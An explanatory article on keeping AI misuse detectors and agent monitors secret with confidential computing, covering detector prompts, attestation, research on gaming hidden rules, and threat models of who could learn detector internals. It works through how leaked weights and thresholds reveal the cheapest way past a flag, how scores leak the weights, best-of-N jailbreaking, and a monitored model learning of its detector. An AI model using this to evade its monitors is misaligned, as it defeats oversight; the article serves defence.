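# Confidential Computing for Keeping AI Safety Detectors Secret

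## What a safety detector and an enclave are

A safety detector is an automated system that reads an AI model's inputs or outputs, or an AI agent's actions, and decides whether to flag or block them. An agent is a model that acts over many steps, for instance by running commands on a computer. Companies that develop large AI models run detectors to catch users who want help with an attack, and agents that go beyond their instructions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists monitoring alongside model alignment, sandboxing and blocking safeguards as one of the company's protections from training through deployment.

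A detector's detection logic consists of the prompts that instruct a judging model, the weights that combine its scores, the thresholds that trigger a flag and sometimes a classifier trained on labelled examples. The detector's owner may want to hide this logic from the people it monitors and from the host, meaning whoever owns or administers the machine it runs on. One way to hide it from the host is confidential computing, a hardware technique that isolates a computation from the rest of the machine. Processor makers developed the technique mainly so that cloud customers could process sensitive data on other people's computers. Hiding a detector is a newer use, and the technique does not suit it perfectly.

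### The parts of a detector

The simplest detector is a written policy and a language model, called a judging model, that applies it. Triton AI's *Safety and security*, a page of developer documentation from the University of California San Diego, contains a policy of a few lines that treats requests for credentials or secret keys as violations. The caller sends the policy and the request to gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that classifies text according to the policy it is given.

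Working prompts can be far longer. Apollo Research, an AI safety company that builds monitoring tools for agents, reproduces one in full in *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026). It has a version of the prompt for each of five failures: exposed credentials; exposed personal data; ignored instructions; security flaws or overreach by the agent; and destructive operations the user did not authorise. The prompt averages about 281 lines and has 15 components. A judging model applies it to a trajectory, the complete record of an agent's session, and returns a severity score from 1 to 10.

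The version for exposed credentials begins with a role for the model and a definition of the failure. It then requires the model to reason in writing through four steps:

1. The model summarises the context and checks it against lists of mitigating and aggravating factors. A key clearly marked as fake lowers the score, and a production environment raises it.
2. It separates what the agent wrote from what the user pasted in, because only the agent's conduct counts.
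3. It makes an inventory of every credential in the transcript and compares each one with lists of mishandling, acceptable practice and edge cases.
4. It assigns the score from a table that ties each number to a "blast radius", meaning who could get hold of the exposed key. A 1 means no exposure, a 5 means that the key sits in an AI provider's logs, and a 10 covers cases such as the root keys of a cloud account on a public website.

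Adjustments then raise or lower the score. Access to customer data adds one or two points, and warning the user about the risk subtracts one. A required output format comes next, followed by a worked example in which an agent copies a live payment key into source code, a configuration file and a console log, and receives an 8.

Apollo also tested which components of the prompt matter by removing them one at a time. It ran the altered prompts on 1,094 trajectories with three judging models and compared the scores with reference scores from a more elaborate grading pipeline. With the full prompt, the models' scores differed from the reference scores by 0.975 points on average. Removing the written reasoning increased this average error by 0.254, removing the severity table by 0.084, and removing the worked example by 0.045. Apollo could not distinguish the effects of most other cuts from noise,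 and a rewrite 45% as long as the original increased the error by only 0.044. Apollo points out that the reference pipeline used the same severity table, so the evidence for the table's value is partly circular.

The lists of mitigating factors and acceptable practices were two of the components that Apollo could drop without loss. Someone trying to evade such a detector would probably most like to read those lists, since they describe what the judge considers innocent behaviour. A component that adds little to accuracy can still reveal a lot, so an owner who worries about leaks has some reason to keep a prompt short.

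Detectors also differ in how much they read and what happens afterwards. Apollo's prompt grades a finished session. Auto mode, Anthropic's monitoring system for its Claude Code agents, decides whether to allow an agent's next action. Other detectors look across many requests, because an attacker can split a harmful job into pieces that each look harmless. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes one of these, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic released as a public beta in November 2026. When it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. The case contains no prompts or responses.

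A judging model's full answer to Apollo's prompt includes its reasoning, the factors it weighed and short quotations from the transcript, so anyone who receives it learns a good deal about both the conversation and the rubric. The owner can instead release a much smaller safety signal, such as a category and a severity.

### A detector with three scores

Some detectors combine several scores into one decision. Take an invented detector that gives every conversation three scores between 0 and 1. A judging model rates how closely the conversation resembles an attempt to steal credentials, a second prompt yields a rating of how far the user disguises the purpose, and a small trained classifier supplies the third score. The owner has given the three scores weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One conversation scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, so its total is

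0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.71.

The detector flags a conversation if its total is at or above a threshold. It flags this conversation at a threshold of 0.70 but not at 0.75.

The weights, the threshold, the two prompts and the classifier are all secrets. The owner sets them once and they apply to every conversation, so a person who learns them can work out the easiest way to get a conversation past the detector. At a threshold of 0.70, lowering the first score from 0.9 to 0.87 brings the total down to 0.695, and the conversation passes. To pass by lowering only the third score, the user would have to bring it from 0.4 to below 0.35.

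The scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and the total of 0.71 are less sensitive because they belong to a single conversation, but they are still not safe to publish. Someone who collected the scores and totals for three sufficiently different conversations would have three linear equations in the three unknown weights, and could easily solve them. A careful owner therefore keeps the scores and the total inside the detector too, and releases only the flag.

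A real detector's secrets are seldom just a file of numbers. Apollo's adjustments (in effect, "add one or two for customer data") function as weights but are written as sentences in a prompt, so hiding only a file of numbers and leaving the prompt readable would protect very little.

### Confidential computing and the enclave

Data can be at rest in storage, in transit across a network, or in use in a computation. Encryption has long protected data in storage and on networks, but not during processing. Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the prompts companies send to AI models sit in memory in readable form while they are processed. Similarly, a detector's owner can store its weights and threshold in an encrypted file and send them to the host over an encrypted connection, but an ordinary program has to decrypt them before it can compute with them.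 From then on, whoever controls the machine can read them from memory.

Homomorphic encryption, a mathematical method of computing on data without decrypting it, would avoid this. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, rejects it as not yet mature enough for AI models at the scale and speed they need, so the remaining option is hardware.

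The standard definition comes from the Confidential Computing Consortium, a body of hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers. In the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), confidential computing is the "protection of data in use" by means of computation in a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". Such an environment, TEE for short, is also called an enclave. To qualify, it must give some assurance of three things:

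- nobody without authorisation can view the data in use inside it (data confidentiality);
- nobody without authorisation can add, remove or alter those data (data integrity);
- nobody without authorisation can add, remove or alter the code that runs there (code integrity).

The outsiders the Consortium has in mind include other programs on the machine, its operating system, its system administrators, the owner of the infrastructure, and the hypervisor, which is the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual machines. In ordinary computing, most of these have unrestricted access to the machine.

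The list does not include secrecy of the code, which the Consortium treats as an optional extra that some enclaves provide, for example to protect a proprietary algorithm. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, notes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the processor needs the initial program in unencrypted form to start it, so the host can read any secrets in that program. This matters less for detectors because their prompts, weights, thresholds and classifier parameters can all be treated as data. A program that contains no secrets can fetch them once the enclave is running and has shown which program it runs.

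An enclave shares the machine's processor and memory chips with everything else on it, and is isolated by encrypting its memory. ANSSI describes three steps. The processor reads data from memory and decrypts them with a key that belongs only to that workload, the workload computes on the readable data inside the enclave, and the processor encrypts the results before they go back to memory. The keys stay in the hardware, where no software, including the operating system, can reach them. An administrator who copies the memory of a machine running the three-score detector should find ciphertext in place of the 0.70. The hardware also turns off debugging tools such as breakpoints and traces, which would otherwise let the host watch the program step by step.

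The main hardware families are Intel SGX, which isolates part of a program; AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX and Arm CCA, which isolate whole virtual machines; Amazon's Nitro Enclaves; and the confidential-computing mode of NVIDIA graphics processors such as the H100. Large judging models run on graphics processors. ANSSI observes that isolating part of a program leaves less code to review, but developers have to restructure their software and cannot use graphics processors. An existing application can move into a confidential virtual machine unchanged, but this adds an entire operating system to the code that needs review.

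### Measurement and remote attestation

Isolation is of little use unless the detector's owner can check remotely whether the host's machine has an enclave and what is running in it. Otherwise, a host could falsely claim to have an enclave and collect the secrets the owner sends.

The remedy starts with a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the code and configuration loaded into the enclave. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing a single character of the file changes the string, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same string. If the hardware includes the threshold in the measurement, an enclave with a threshold of 0.75 has a different measurement from one with a threshold of 0.70.

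Remote attestation delivers the measurement to a remote party. In the Consortium's outline, that party opens a secure connection and sends a challenge, typically a nonce (a random number used only once). The enclave passes the challenge to a trusted hardware component, which gathers evidence of what is running, signs it together with the challenge using a key that never leaves the chip, and returns the result. Bicakci (2026) reduces the recipient's work to three checks in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*.

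| Check | What the recipient compares | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The signature against the chip maker's certificates | Ordinary software posing as an enclave |
| Expected hash | The measurement against a reference value the recipient trusts | A genuine enclave running the wrong program |
| Fresh nonce | The number in the reply against the number sent | An old, once-valid statement that someone recorded and replayed |

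If all three succeed, the owner has evidence that the approved program started in a genuine enclave, and can release the keys to the secret material. This evidence doesn't show whether the program makes good decisions. AI governance also uses "attestation" more loosely. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* also applies the word to assurances about a model's performance or fairness, which a chip's signature does not cover.

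### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software in which a flaw could break the security of the whole system. On an ordinary cloud server, it includes the processor, the host's operating system, the hypervisor, the guest operating system and the application. An enclave removes the host's operating system and the hypervisor from the trusted computing base.

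ANSSI divides the remainder into the manufacturer's part, which is the processor with its firmware, and the user's part, which is everything that runs inside the enclave. The owner of the three-score detector therefore still relies on Intel, AMD or another chip maker to have built the isolation correctly and kept its signing keys safe. The owner also relies on the detector's own code. If a careless programmer has it write the threshold to an unprotected log, the threshold can leak even though the enclave works correctly. Some of the user's part may also come from someone else, because cloud companies often supply the firmware that boots a confidential virtual machine.

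The Consortium's stated goal is to ensure that attacks by the platform's owner or operator are not "economically or logically viable". It does not claim absolute security, and it concedes that a nation state may judge viability differently from an ordinary criminal.

### Two uses that look alike

Most news about enclaves and AI concerns customer privacy. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, says that neither it nor the cloud provider can see what customers process in its Model Vault service. OpenAI began a closed test of a similar service, Private Inference, in November 2026, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. Both services are designed to keep customers' secrets from the AI provider.

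Keeping a detector secret means protecting the developer's detection logic, rather than a user's data, from the host and anyone else who might gain access to the machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic make a similar distinction between confidential data (a user's inputs and outputs) and a confidential model (its weights and architecture). They stress that a system can protect either or both, and that each needs its own design. NVIDIA says the biggest risk for model providers is that the infrastructure's owner will steal the weights. A detector's prompts and thresholds are much smaller than a model's weights, but they are exposed to the owner in the same way.

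The two uses are easy to confuse because both involve detectors. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across a customer's interactions while keeping OpenAI's promise of zero data retention, which means storing no prompts or responses after a request is processed. The rollout began in September. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the OpenAI engineer who leads its Private Stack team, argues more generally that confidential computing and attestation can support strong safety guardrails without routine human access to conversations. These measures protect the customer's text from OpenAI's staff. Whether the customer or a cloud company can learn OpenAI's thresholds is a separate question.

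The two also conflict on openness. Customers can be more confident that their data will stay private if they can see the code that will read it. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the provider publishes its source code and the code's fingerprints, and auditors compare those fingerprints with the hardware's signed certificates. Cohere plans to release its serving software as open source for much the same reason. The owner of a secret detector can publish the surrounding program but must withhold the prompts and numbers that determine what the detector flags.

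Bicakci's proposal is similar to the secret detector, though it doesn't concern AI misuse. A public agency uses a language model to help score grant applications. It wants to hide the scoring rubric because applicants who knew it would write for the rubric instead of the science. It must also show auditors that it applied the rubric it declared. Bicakci puts the rubric and the model in an enclave, which hides them from a cloud operator with access to the hypervisor. Keeping them from applicants depends mostly on the agency's disclosure policy, which the enclave helps enforce.

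For AI developers, the host is often another company. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is available directly from Anthropic and through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. Help Net Security reports that in Bedrock and in deployments that Google manages, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and all data stays within its environment. In those cases, the detector runs on machines that its developer does not control.

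## The case for keeping detection methods secret

The usual reason for hiding a detector is that people who know how it works will get around it. This is plausible, but secrecy has costs too, and the reasoning depends on several assumptions. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The people a detector watches change their behaviour to avoid its flags.
2. Knowing the detection logic makes this cheaper for them.
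3. They cannot learn the logic as cheaply by other means.
4. The benefit of hiding it outweighs the cost to honest users and to overseers.

The argument depends on all four. If people could work out the logic from a handful of refusals, for instance, the owner would take on the drawbacks of secrecy and gain almost nothing. Most of the theory and field evidence comes from loans, school admissions and welfare programmes, so it applies only in part to AI detectors.

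### People adapt to the rules that judge them

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that children whose parents own many books do better at school. A school could choose applicants by the number of books their parents own, but this would work only until parents heard about it and bought books they didn't intend to read. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

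Hardt and colleagues model the problem as a game with two moves. The decision-maker publishes a classifier, here a rule that accepts or rejects people according to their features. Each person then sees the rule and may change their features at some cost. Acceptance is worth +1 and rejection −1, so turning a rejection into an acceptance gains 2, and people make the change only if it costs less than 2. In symbols, a person with features x chooses the features y that maximise

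f(y) − c(x, y),

where f(y) is the decision and c(x, y) is the cost of getting from x to y. The decision-maker wants the decision to be right about x, the features the person started with.

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a loan, with credit scores spread evenly from 500 to 700. Those who start above 600 would repay, and the others would not. Raising a score by 25 points takes 1 unit of effort, and a loan is worth 2 units to each applicant, so applicants will climb just under 50 points to get one. If the bank publishes a cutoff of 600, the applicants between 550 and 600 climb to it, and the bank makes 250 bad loans. If the bank anticipates this, it can publish a cutoff of 650 instead. Applicants between 600 and 650 climb to the new cutoff, those below 600 would have to climb too far, and the bank makes no mistakes. However, 250 good borrowers now have to put effort into raising their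 scores.

People also adapt to rules they only partly understand. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) studied a poverty score that Colombia used to decide who received subsidised health insurance. Urban families qualified with a score of 47 or less out of 100. In the early years, many people thought that being interviewed for the score made them eligible, and many local politicians held unusually large numbers of interviews around elections.

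Adaptation isn't always bad for the rule's owner. An exam makes students study, and publishing that a detector looks for credential theft may deter a user from trying it. Whether publication has this effect depends on what the detector looks for. Hardt and colleagues, who tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, observed that a message meant to spread malware is useless to the spammer without its link. A detector that looked only for things an attacker cannot do without would gain little from secrecy. But judging prompts such as Apollo's also cover context and apparent purpose, and a user can often change how these look without giving up the harmful aim.

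Some of the behaviour that detectors catch is accidental. An agent that copies a live key into a log by mistake is not trying to evade detection, so hiding the detector from its user achieves little.

### How much knowing the rule helps

Colombian officials learned the formula for the poverty score sometime after July 1997. A sharp jump then appeared in the distribution of scores, exactly at the cutoff of 47. Separate household surveys, in which nobody had anything to gain, showed no jump. Camacho and Conover also looked for municipalities where unusually many families had given almost identical answers in the same month. Of these families, 97% scored below the cutoff, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. The recorded scores mostly matched the recorded answers, so the cheats had generally changed the answers rather than the final score, which is easier to do well if you know the formula.

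Those officials handled the data themselves, which few users of an AI model can do. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes a closer parallel, an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, and were offered money if it classified them as, for example, high earners. Some saw the app's exact formula, while others knew only the prize. The formula for high earners rewarded making calls and penalised sending texts. People who couldn't see it tended to do the opposite, though the responses were noisy, and people who could see it moved closer to what it rewarded. Across all the target classifications, a standard model's typical prediction error was about 23% higher when the formula was shown ($4.93) than when it was hidden ($4.00).

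Better design can partly replace secrecy. Björkegren and colleagues measured how hard each behaviour was to fake, found that outgoing texts were especially easy, and built a second model that relied less on easily faked behaviour. Its error with the formula shown was $4.31, only 8% more than the standard model's error with the formula hidden. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method that, for a broad class of cost functions, comes arbitrarily close to the best achievable accuracy against people who know the rule. They also prove that for general cost functions, even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable, and they accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary for good performance.

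Both methods require the owner to know roughly how much effort each change takes for the people being judged. Björkegren and colleagues could measure this by paying people to send more texts. It would be much harder to estimate the effort of each way of rewording a request to a language model, and many rewordings would take almost none. Good design therefore reduces the value of secrecy for a detector, but probably by less than it did in Kenya.

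### When hiding the rule backfires

A hidden rule still leaves people guessing, and their guesses can hurt the owner. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study a firm that builds a rule to withstand gaming and then keeps it secret, while applicants estimate it from the results of people they know. They define the price of opacity as

err(f, f̂) − err(f, f),

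where f is the real rule and f̂ is the applicants' estimate of it. The first term is the share of people the firm misjudges when they adapt to their estimate, and the second is the share it misjudges when they adapt to the published rule. If the price is positive, the firm would have made fewer mistakes by publishing.

Suppose the bank with the cutoff of 650 hides it, and everyone guesses 630. Applicants between 600 and 630 raise their scores only to 630, and those between 630 and 650 do nothing because they think they already qualify. The bank rejects all 250 applicants in these two groups, although every one would repay. It made no mistakes when it published the cutoff, so hiding it raises the error rate by 25 percentage points, an increase called the price of opacity.

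The guess was wrong about only the 100 people whose scores started between 630 and 650, but it led to mistakes about 250 people, whom Ghalme and colleagues call the enlargement set. This set can be large even when the guess is good, because people who adapt gather near the boundary, where a small error matters most. A guess that is too high causes mistakes by discouraging people from adapting. If everyone guesses 670, applicants between 600 and 620 give up, which raises the error rate by 10 percentage points.

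In general, hiding the rule must cause more mistakes than it corrects if the enlargement set contains more than twice the share of people that the published rule would misjudge. Everyone in this set would get in under the published rule but is rejected under the hidden one. Rejecting those who deserved to get in is a new mistake, while rejecting the others corrects an old one. The corrections cannot outnumber the mistakes that the published rule would have made, so in a set more than twice that size, most of the rejections must be new mistakes.

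Ghalme and colleagues used 20,222 real loan requests from the lending site Prosper to simulate how applicants would adapt. Hiding the rule reduced accuracy by about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few decisions, and by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. In one case, an applicant would have received a loan with her true features, but nearly all her contacts had failed to get one, so she misjudged the rule, changed her features and lost the loan.

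The result depends on the bank having raised its cutoff because it expected applicants to know it. Suppose the bank instead hides the plain cutoff of 600 and everyone guesses 590. People who raise their scores to 590 still fail, and the bank makes no mistakes, compared with 250 if it had published the cutoff. The price of opacity is then minus 25 points, and Ghalme and colleagues also found cases where it is negative. The practical lesson is that an owner who toughens a rule because everyone will know it should be wary of then hiding it, not that every rule should be published. Even this lesson did not hold in a test in Kenya with real people instead of simulated ones, where the model built to resist gaming had an error of $3.80 when hidden and $4.31 when shown.

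In misuse detection, the counterparts of good borrowers who are refused loans are honest users whose work looks suspicious, such as professional security testers. If they knew which signals the detector used, they could supply the context that clears them. Most honest users never come near the threshold and don't adapt to it, so opacity probably does less harm in misuse detection than in lending, and the harm falls mainly on a few professions.

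### Learning the rule by other means

Hardt and colleagues write that "secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem" because information leaks and outsiders can often learn a rule from its decisions. In Germany, a campaign collected data from the public to reverse-engineer SCHUFA, a secret credit-scoring algorithm. In a simulation with a single feature, Ghalme and colleagues found that about 30 example decisions were enough to guess the cutoff almost exactly. A long prompt applied by a language model is much harder to reconstruct than one cutoff, but an attacker may not need all of it. The difficulty also depends heavily on how much the detector's answers reveal.

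*OpenAI's new safety tools are designed to make AI models harder to jailbreak* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, who said that his group had stumbled on a method that bypassed all the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time. He concluded that determined attackers will probably succeed whether or not developers publish their classifiers.

That remark, made to a journalist in 2025, was about safeguards as a whole. Even if it is right, secrecy can make attacks harder. Probing a live detector takes time and may get the attacker's account closed, while reading a leaked prompt avoids both. The premise also fails completely for a host that can read the detector's memory, which an enclave is meant to prevent.

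### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the linguist and cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published a list of requirements for military ciphers. One was that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Another was that its users must be able to change the key whenever they liked. The modern version of the principle is that a cipher should stay safe when the adversary knows everything about it except the key. This is because users can make a stolen key useless by changing it, whereas a design is hard to replace once an enemy has it. The principle doesn't require anyone to publish a cipher or imply that hiding the design is harmful.

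Björkegren and colleagues criticise the common industry practice of hiding a decision rule and updating it now and then as "security through obscurity". Whether this criticism applies to a detector depends on how far its secrets resemble a key. Replacing a cipher's key is cheap, a new random key is as good as the old one, and the old key gives no help in finding the new one. The parts of a detector compare poorly:

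| Part | What it takes to replace | How far an old copy helps against the new one |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Moments, but the change alters the balance of missed attacks and false alarms | A great deal, since useful values lie close together |
| Scoring weights | Little work, then new tests of accuracy | A great deal, since the same signals still matter |
| Judging prompt | An edit, then new tests of accuracy | Considerably, since it describes the same misconduct |
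| Trained classifier | Often new labelled examples, and retraining | Partly, since the new one learns from similar examples |
| Judging model | A new model, or further training of the old one | Partly, since related models can share weaknesses |

The threshold is the easiest part to change, but it makes a poor key because it has so few possible values. A threshold between 0 and 1 with two decimal places has 101, most of which would make the detector useless, while a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The prompt would make a better key because it can be worded in far more ways, but rewording it does not change what counts as misuse. The classifier and the judging model are mostly part of the mechanism.

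A detector has no single part, like a cryptographic key, that can protect the system when everything else is public. It also makes mistakes even when it works as designed, and anyone with a full copy can search for them in private. By Kerckhoffs's standard, an owner should assume that the logic will leak and build a detector that still catches a good deal afterwards. Secrecy can then make the detector stronger, but the detector doesn't rely on it alone.

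Frequently replacing a detector helps less if old versions leak. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) analyses a decision-maker that hides its current rule from people who know all its earlier rules and respond to a weighted average of them. Compared with revealing the current rule, this can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by a factor on the order of 1/(1 − γ), where γ, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly people discount old rules. When γ is 0.9, the factor is roughly ten. Under other conditions, the factor is the largest number of different starting points that people can make look the same. These results are worst cases for rules chosen without randomness, and they don't apply to an owner whose retired prompts stay secret. They are still a reason to protect old versions as carefully as current ones.

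### Safety classifiers that anyone can download

Some developers publish much of the mechanism. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced the release of a judging model in two sizes, with trained parameters that anyone can download and modify. Whoever runs the model can change its policy without retraining it. This closely resembles Kerckhoffs's division, since the model is public and the policy's author may keep the policy private.

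OpenAI also outlined its internal system, in which small, fast classifiers pick out relevant content in areas such as biology and self-harm, and a larger internal model called Safety Reasoner then reviews it. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, prepared with the open-safety-tools group ROOST, explains how to write a policy. OpenAI even released ready-made policies, written as prompts, with *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026).

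These releases are a counterexample to the idea that every part of a detector must stay secret, but they don't show that publication is without risk. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at Mila, told Nolan that the release would make it easier to find ways around these classifiers and similar safeguards. Nolan adds that attacks developed on open models sometimes work on closed ones, so publishing a judging model can weaken other detectors too, even if their policies stay private. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute accepted that there might be "short-term pain" but expected stronger defences in the long term, because more people could find and fix weaknesses. The same argument is traditionally made for open cipher design, but it is weaker for classifiers because fixing one mistake in a classifier gives little assurance about the rest. None of these experts offered measurements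 to support their views.

Firms that withhold details usually say they do so to prevent gaming. Björkegren and colleagues report that many technology companies believe transparency would make their automated decisions worse, and Bicakci gives the same reason for hiding a grant-scoring rubric from applicants. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard partly on internal safety policies, but didn't explain in its announcement why those policies remain internal. Triton AI also gives no reason for advising developers not to show users the model's reasoning.

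### Whether the benefit is worth the cost

The final premise is the hardest to establish, because the owner gets most of the benefit while much of the harm falls on other people. In the loan simulations, when applicants had seen few decisions, the hidden rule rejected roughly half of the creditworthy people whom the published rule would have approved. Applicants with few contacts to learn from were at a particular disadvantage. Publication is unfair in a different way, because some people can game a rule more easily than others. In Kenya, Björkegren and colleagues estimated that gaming was 2.5 times easier for someone at the 90th percentile of skill than for someone at the 10th. Secrecy also makes oversight harder, since outsiders who can't examine a detector have trouble judging whether the premise is true of it.

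Widely shared classifiers could also entrench one organisation's view of safety. John Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist whom Nolan quotes, warns that this could happen if the whole industry adopts OpenAI's standards. His concern is about everyone using the same published tool, so it is not a reason for a developer to keep its own tool secret.

An owner can keep some parts of a detector secret and publish others. Telling users that a detector looks for credential theft helps honest people avoid it and tells a thief almost nothing new. A thief would gain much more from learning that the threshold is 0.70, or which circumstances lower the score. The case for secrecy is therefore strong for weights, thresholds and detailed prompts, but weak for the list of forbidden conduct. It is also stronger for a detector of attempts to build biological weapons, where one miss could be catastrophic,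 than for a detector of rude language, where mistakes in either direction do little harm and many innocent people come close to breaking the rule.

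## Who could learn a detector's internals

An enclave hides a detector's internals from some people but not others, so whether it is worth using depends on whom the owner is worried about. A threat model lists the parties who might attack a system, the access each has and what each would gain. A detector's owner has six such parties to consider, and the hardest to deal with is a customer who holds the data the detector has to read.

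### Six parties and their access

The cloud host has the most technical ability to learn a detector's internals, since on an ordinary server its administrators could copy the judging prompts and the threshold out of memory. Metz (2026) reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the cloud service runs the Anthropic software that scans customers' stored conversations. Anthropic offers this monitoring on Amazon's and Google's clouds and plans to add Microsoft's. If all three receive the same thresholds, a leak at one would expose the detector on all of them.

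A cloud company has little reason to evade a misuse detector, but it may sell its own AI models, as Amazon and Google do, and could save work by copying a rival's detector. A dishonest administrator could also sell the detector's threshold to someone who wants to evade it. An enclave keeps the host's staff from reading the detector's memory, but it doesn't hide the results from them. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that, under AWS's standard terms for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS staff may review traffic that a classifier has flagged. Those reviewers can see what the classifier flags even if it runs in an enclave.

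If the detector runs on machines that a customer administers, the customer has just as much power and more reason to use it. A customer company may want fewer alerts and no suspended accounts, and an employee who is stealing data with an AI agent's help would want to know what the detector misses. An enclave also keeps these administrators out of the detector's memory, but a customer who controls the detector's input can still send it invented conversations and see which ones produce an alert.

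The developer's employees who write the detector's prompts and tune its weights already know them, so no hardware can keep them secret from these people. They could sell what they know, take it to a new employer or use it to avoid monitoring of their own work. An enclave is more useful against the larger group of employees who run the servers but don't need to see the detection logic. It can keep out even those with root access (full administrative control), a point the LessWrong essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* makes about user data. This protection fails if readable copies are also stored in a shared code repository or an old test log.

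What an outside intruder could learn depends on where they break in. An intruder who takes over the host faces the same barrier as the host's administrators, but one who gets into a prompt writer's laptop doesn't face it. Intruders can also enter through a customer's account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports misuse that involved stolen credentials of the company's business customers. Such an intruder can see whatever the customer's account can access, which may include the alerts about the intrusion.

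Competitors rarely have access to more than they can buy as customers or learn by hiring staff. Copying a detector would save them the cost of developing one. The loss is mostly commercial, since a rival who catches attackers with a copied prompt does the public no harm, but each extra copy could also leak. An enclave helps against a competitor only if that competitor also hosts the detector.

That leaves the ordinary user, who sees refusals, warnings and perhaps a suspended account. An enclave doesn't help here, because these decisions have to leave it to have any effect. Reconstructing a detector's long prompt from them would take many attempts, but some attackers don't try to learn how the detector works. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will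 work. The owner can defend against such users by revealing less in each decision, limiting the number of attempts and looking at many requests together.

The monitored AI model could also learn about its detector if a description appeared in its training data or in files on a machine where it works.

| Party | Access | What it would gain | Does an enclave stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Administers the machine, and may review flagged traffic | A rival's detector to copy, or secrets that a dishonest employee could sell | Largely, for the memory; not for the results |
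| Customer who hosts the monitoring | Administers the machine, supplies the data and receives alerts | Fewer alerts, or cover for an insider | It stops direct reading, but not experiments with invented input |
| Developer's staff | Some write the logic, others only run the servers | Something to sell or take to a new job, or a way round monitoring of their own work | Only those who run the servers |
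| Outside intruder | Whatever the compromised machine or account can reach | A way to evade the detector, or goods to sell | Only if the intruder broke into the host |
| Competitor | An ordinary customer's account, or former employees of the developer | A detector without the development cost | Only if the competitor is also the host |
| User who sees only decisions | Sends requests and sees refusals or suspensions | A way to get a harmful request through | No |

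### Anthropic's 30-day rule

A detector needs a store of past conversations to look at many requests together. *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* (The Next Web, 2026) recounts an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access and which security tools would detect it. Each conversation looks like ordinary research, but together they look like preparation for an attack.

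Many business customers had zero-data-retention agreements, which ruled out such a store. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic ended zero data retention for its most capable models, which it calls Mythos-class, and began keeping all their prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offers them. The rule first covered Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but adds safeguards, mainly for cybersecurity and biology.

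Anthropic holds the records if the customer buys from it directly or through its Claude Platform on AWS. If the customer uses Amazon Bedrock or Google's Agent Platform, the records stay with the cloud provider. Eligible organisations can add encryption keys that they manage. Automated systems scan the records, and a small set of approved reviewers can open flagged conversations. Each access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the records after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them.

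Anthropic's explanation of the rule doesn't describe an appeals procedure, but reviewers who can open the flagged conversation at least have the evidence to settle a dispute. The arrangement also helps keep a detector secret, because the conversations are sent to the detector and the customer never has access to the machine it runs on. On Bedrock and Google's platform, however, the cloud company does have access to that machine.

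The policy reduced customers' privacy. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a risk report in which Anthropic predicted that the policy would be unpopular and called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks" that span several requests. Banks and other regulated firms found it hard to accept because they would have had to notify their own customers and rewrite contracts to add Anthropic as another holder of sensitive data, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains.

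The rule remains the default. Anthropic added Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 to the list in *Covered Models* on 9 November, bringing the total to six. Eligible customers may use the Fable models with zero data retention for a limited time while Anthropic introduces a replacement, but classifiers still check their requests in real time.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

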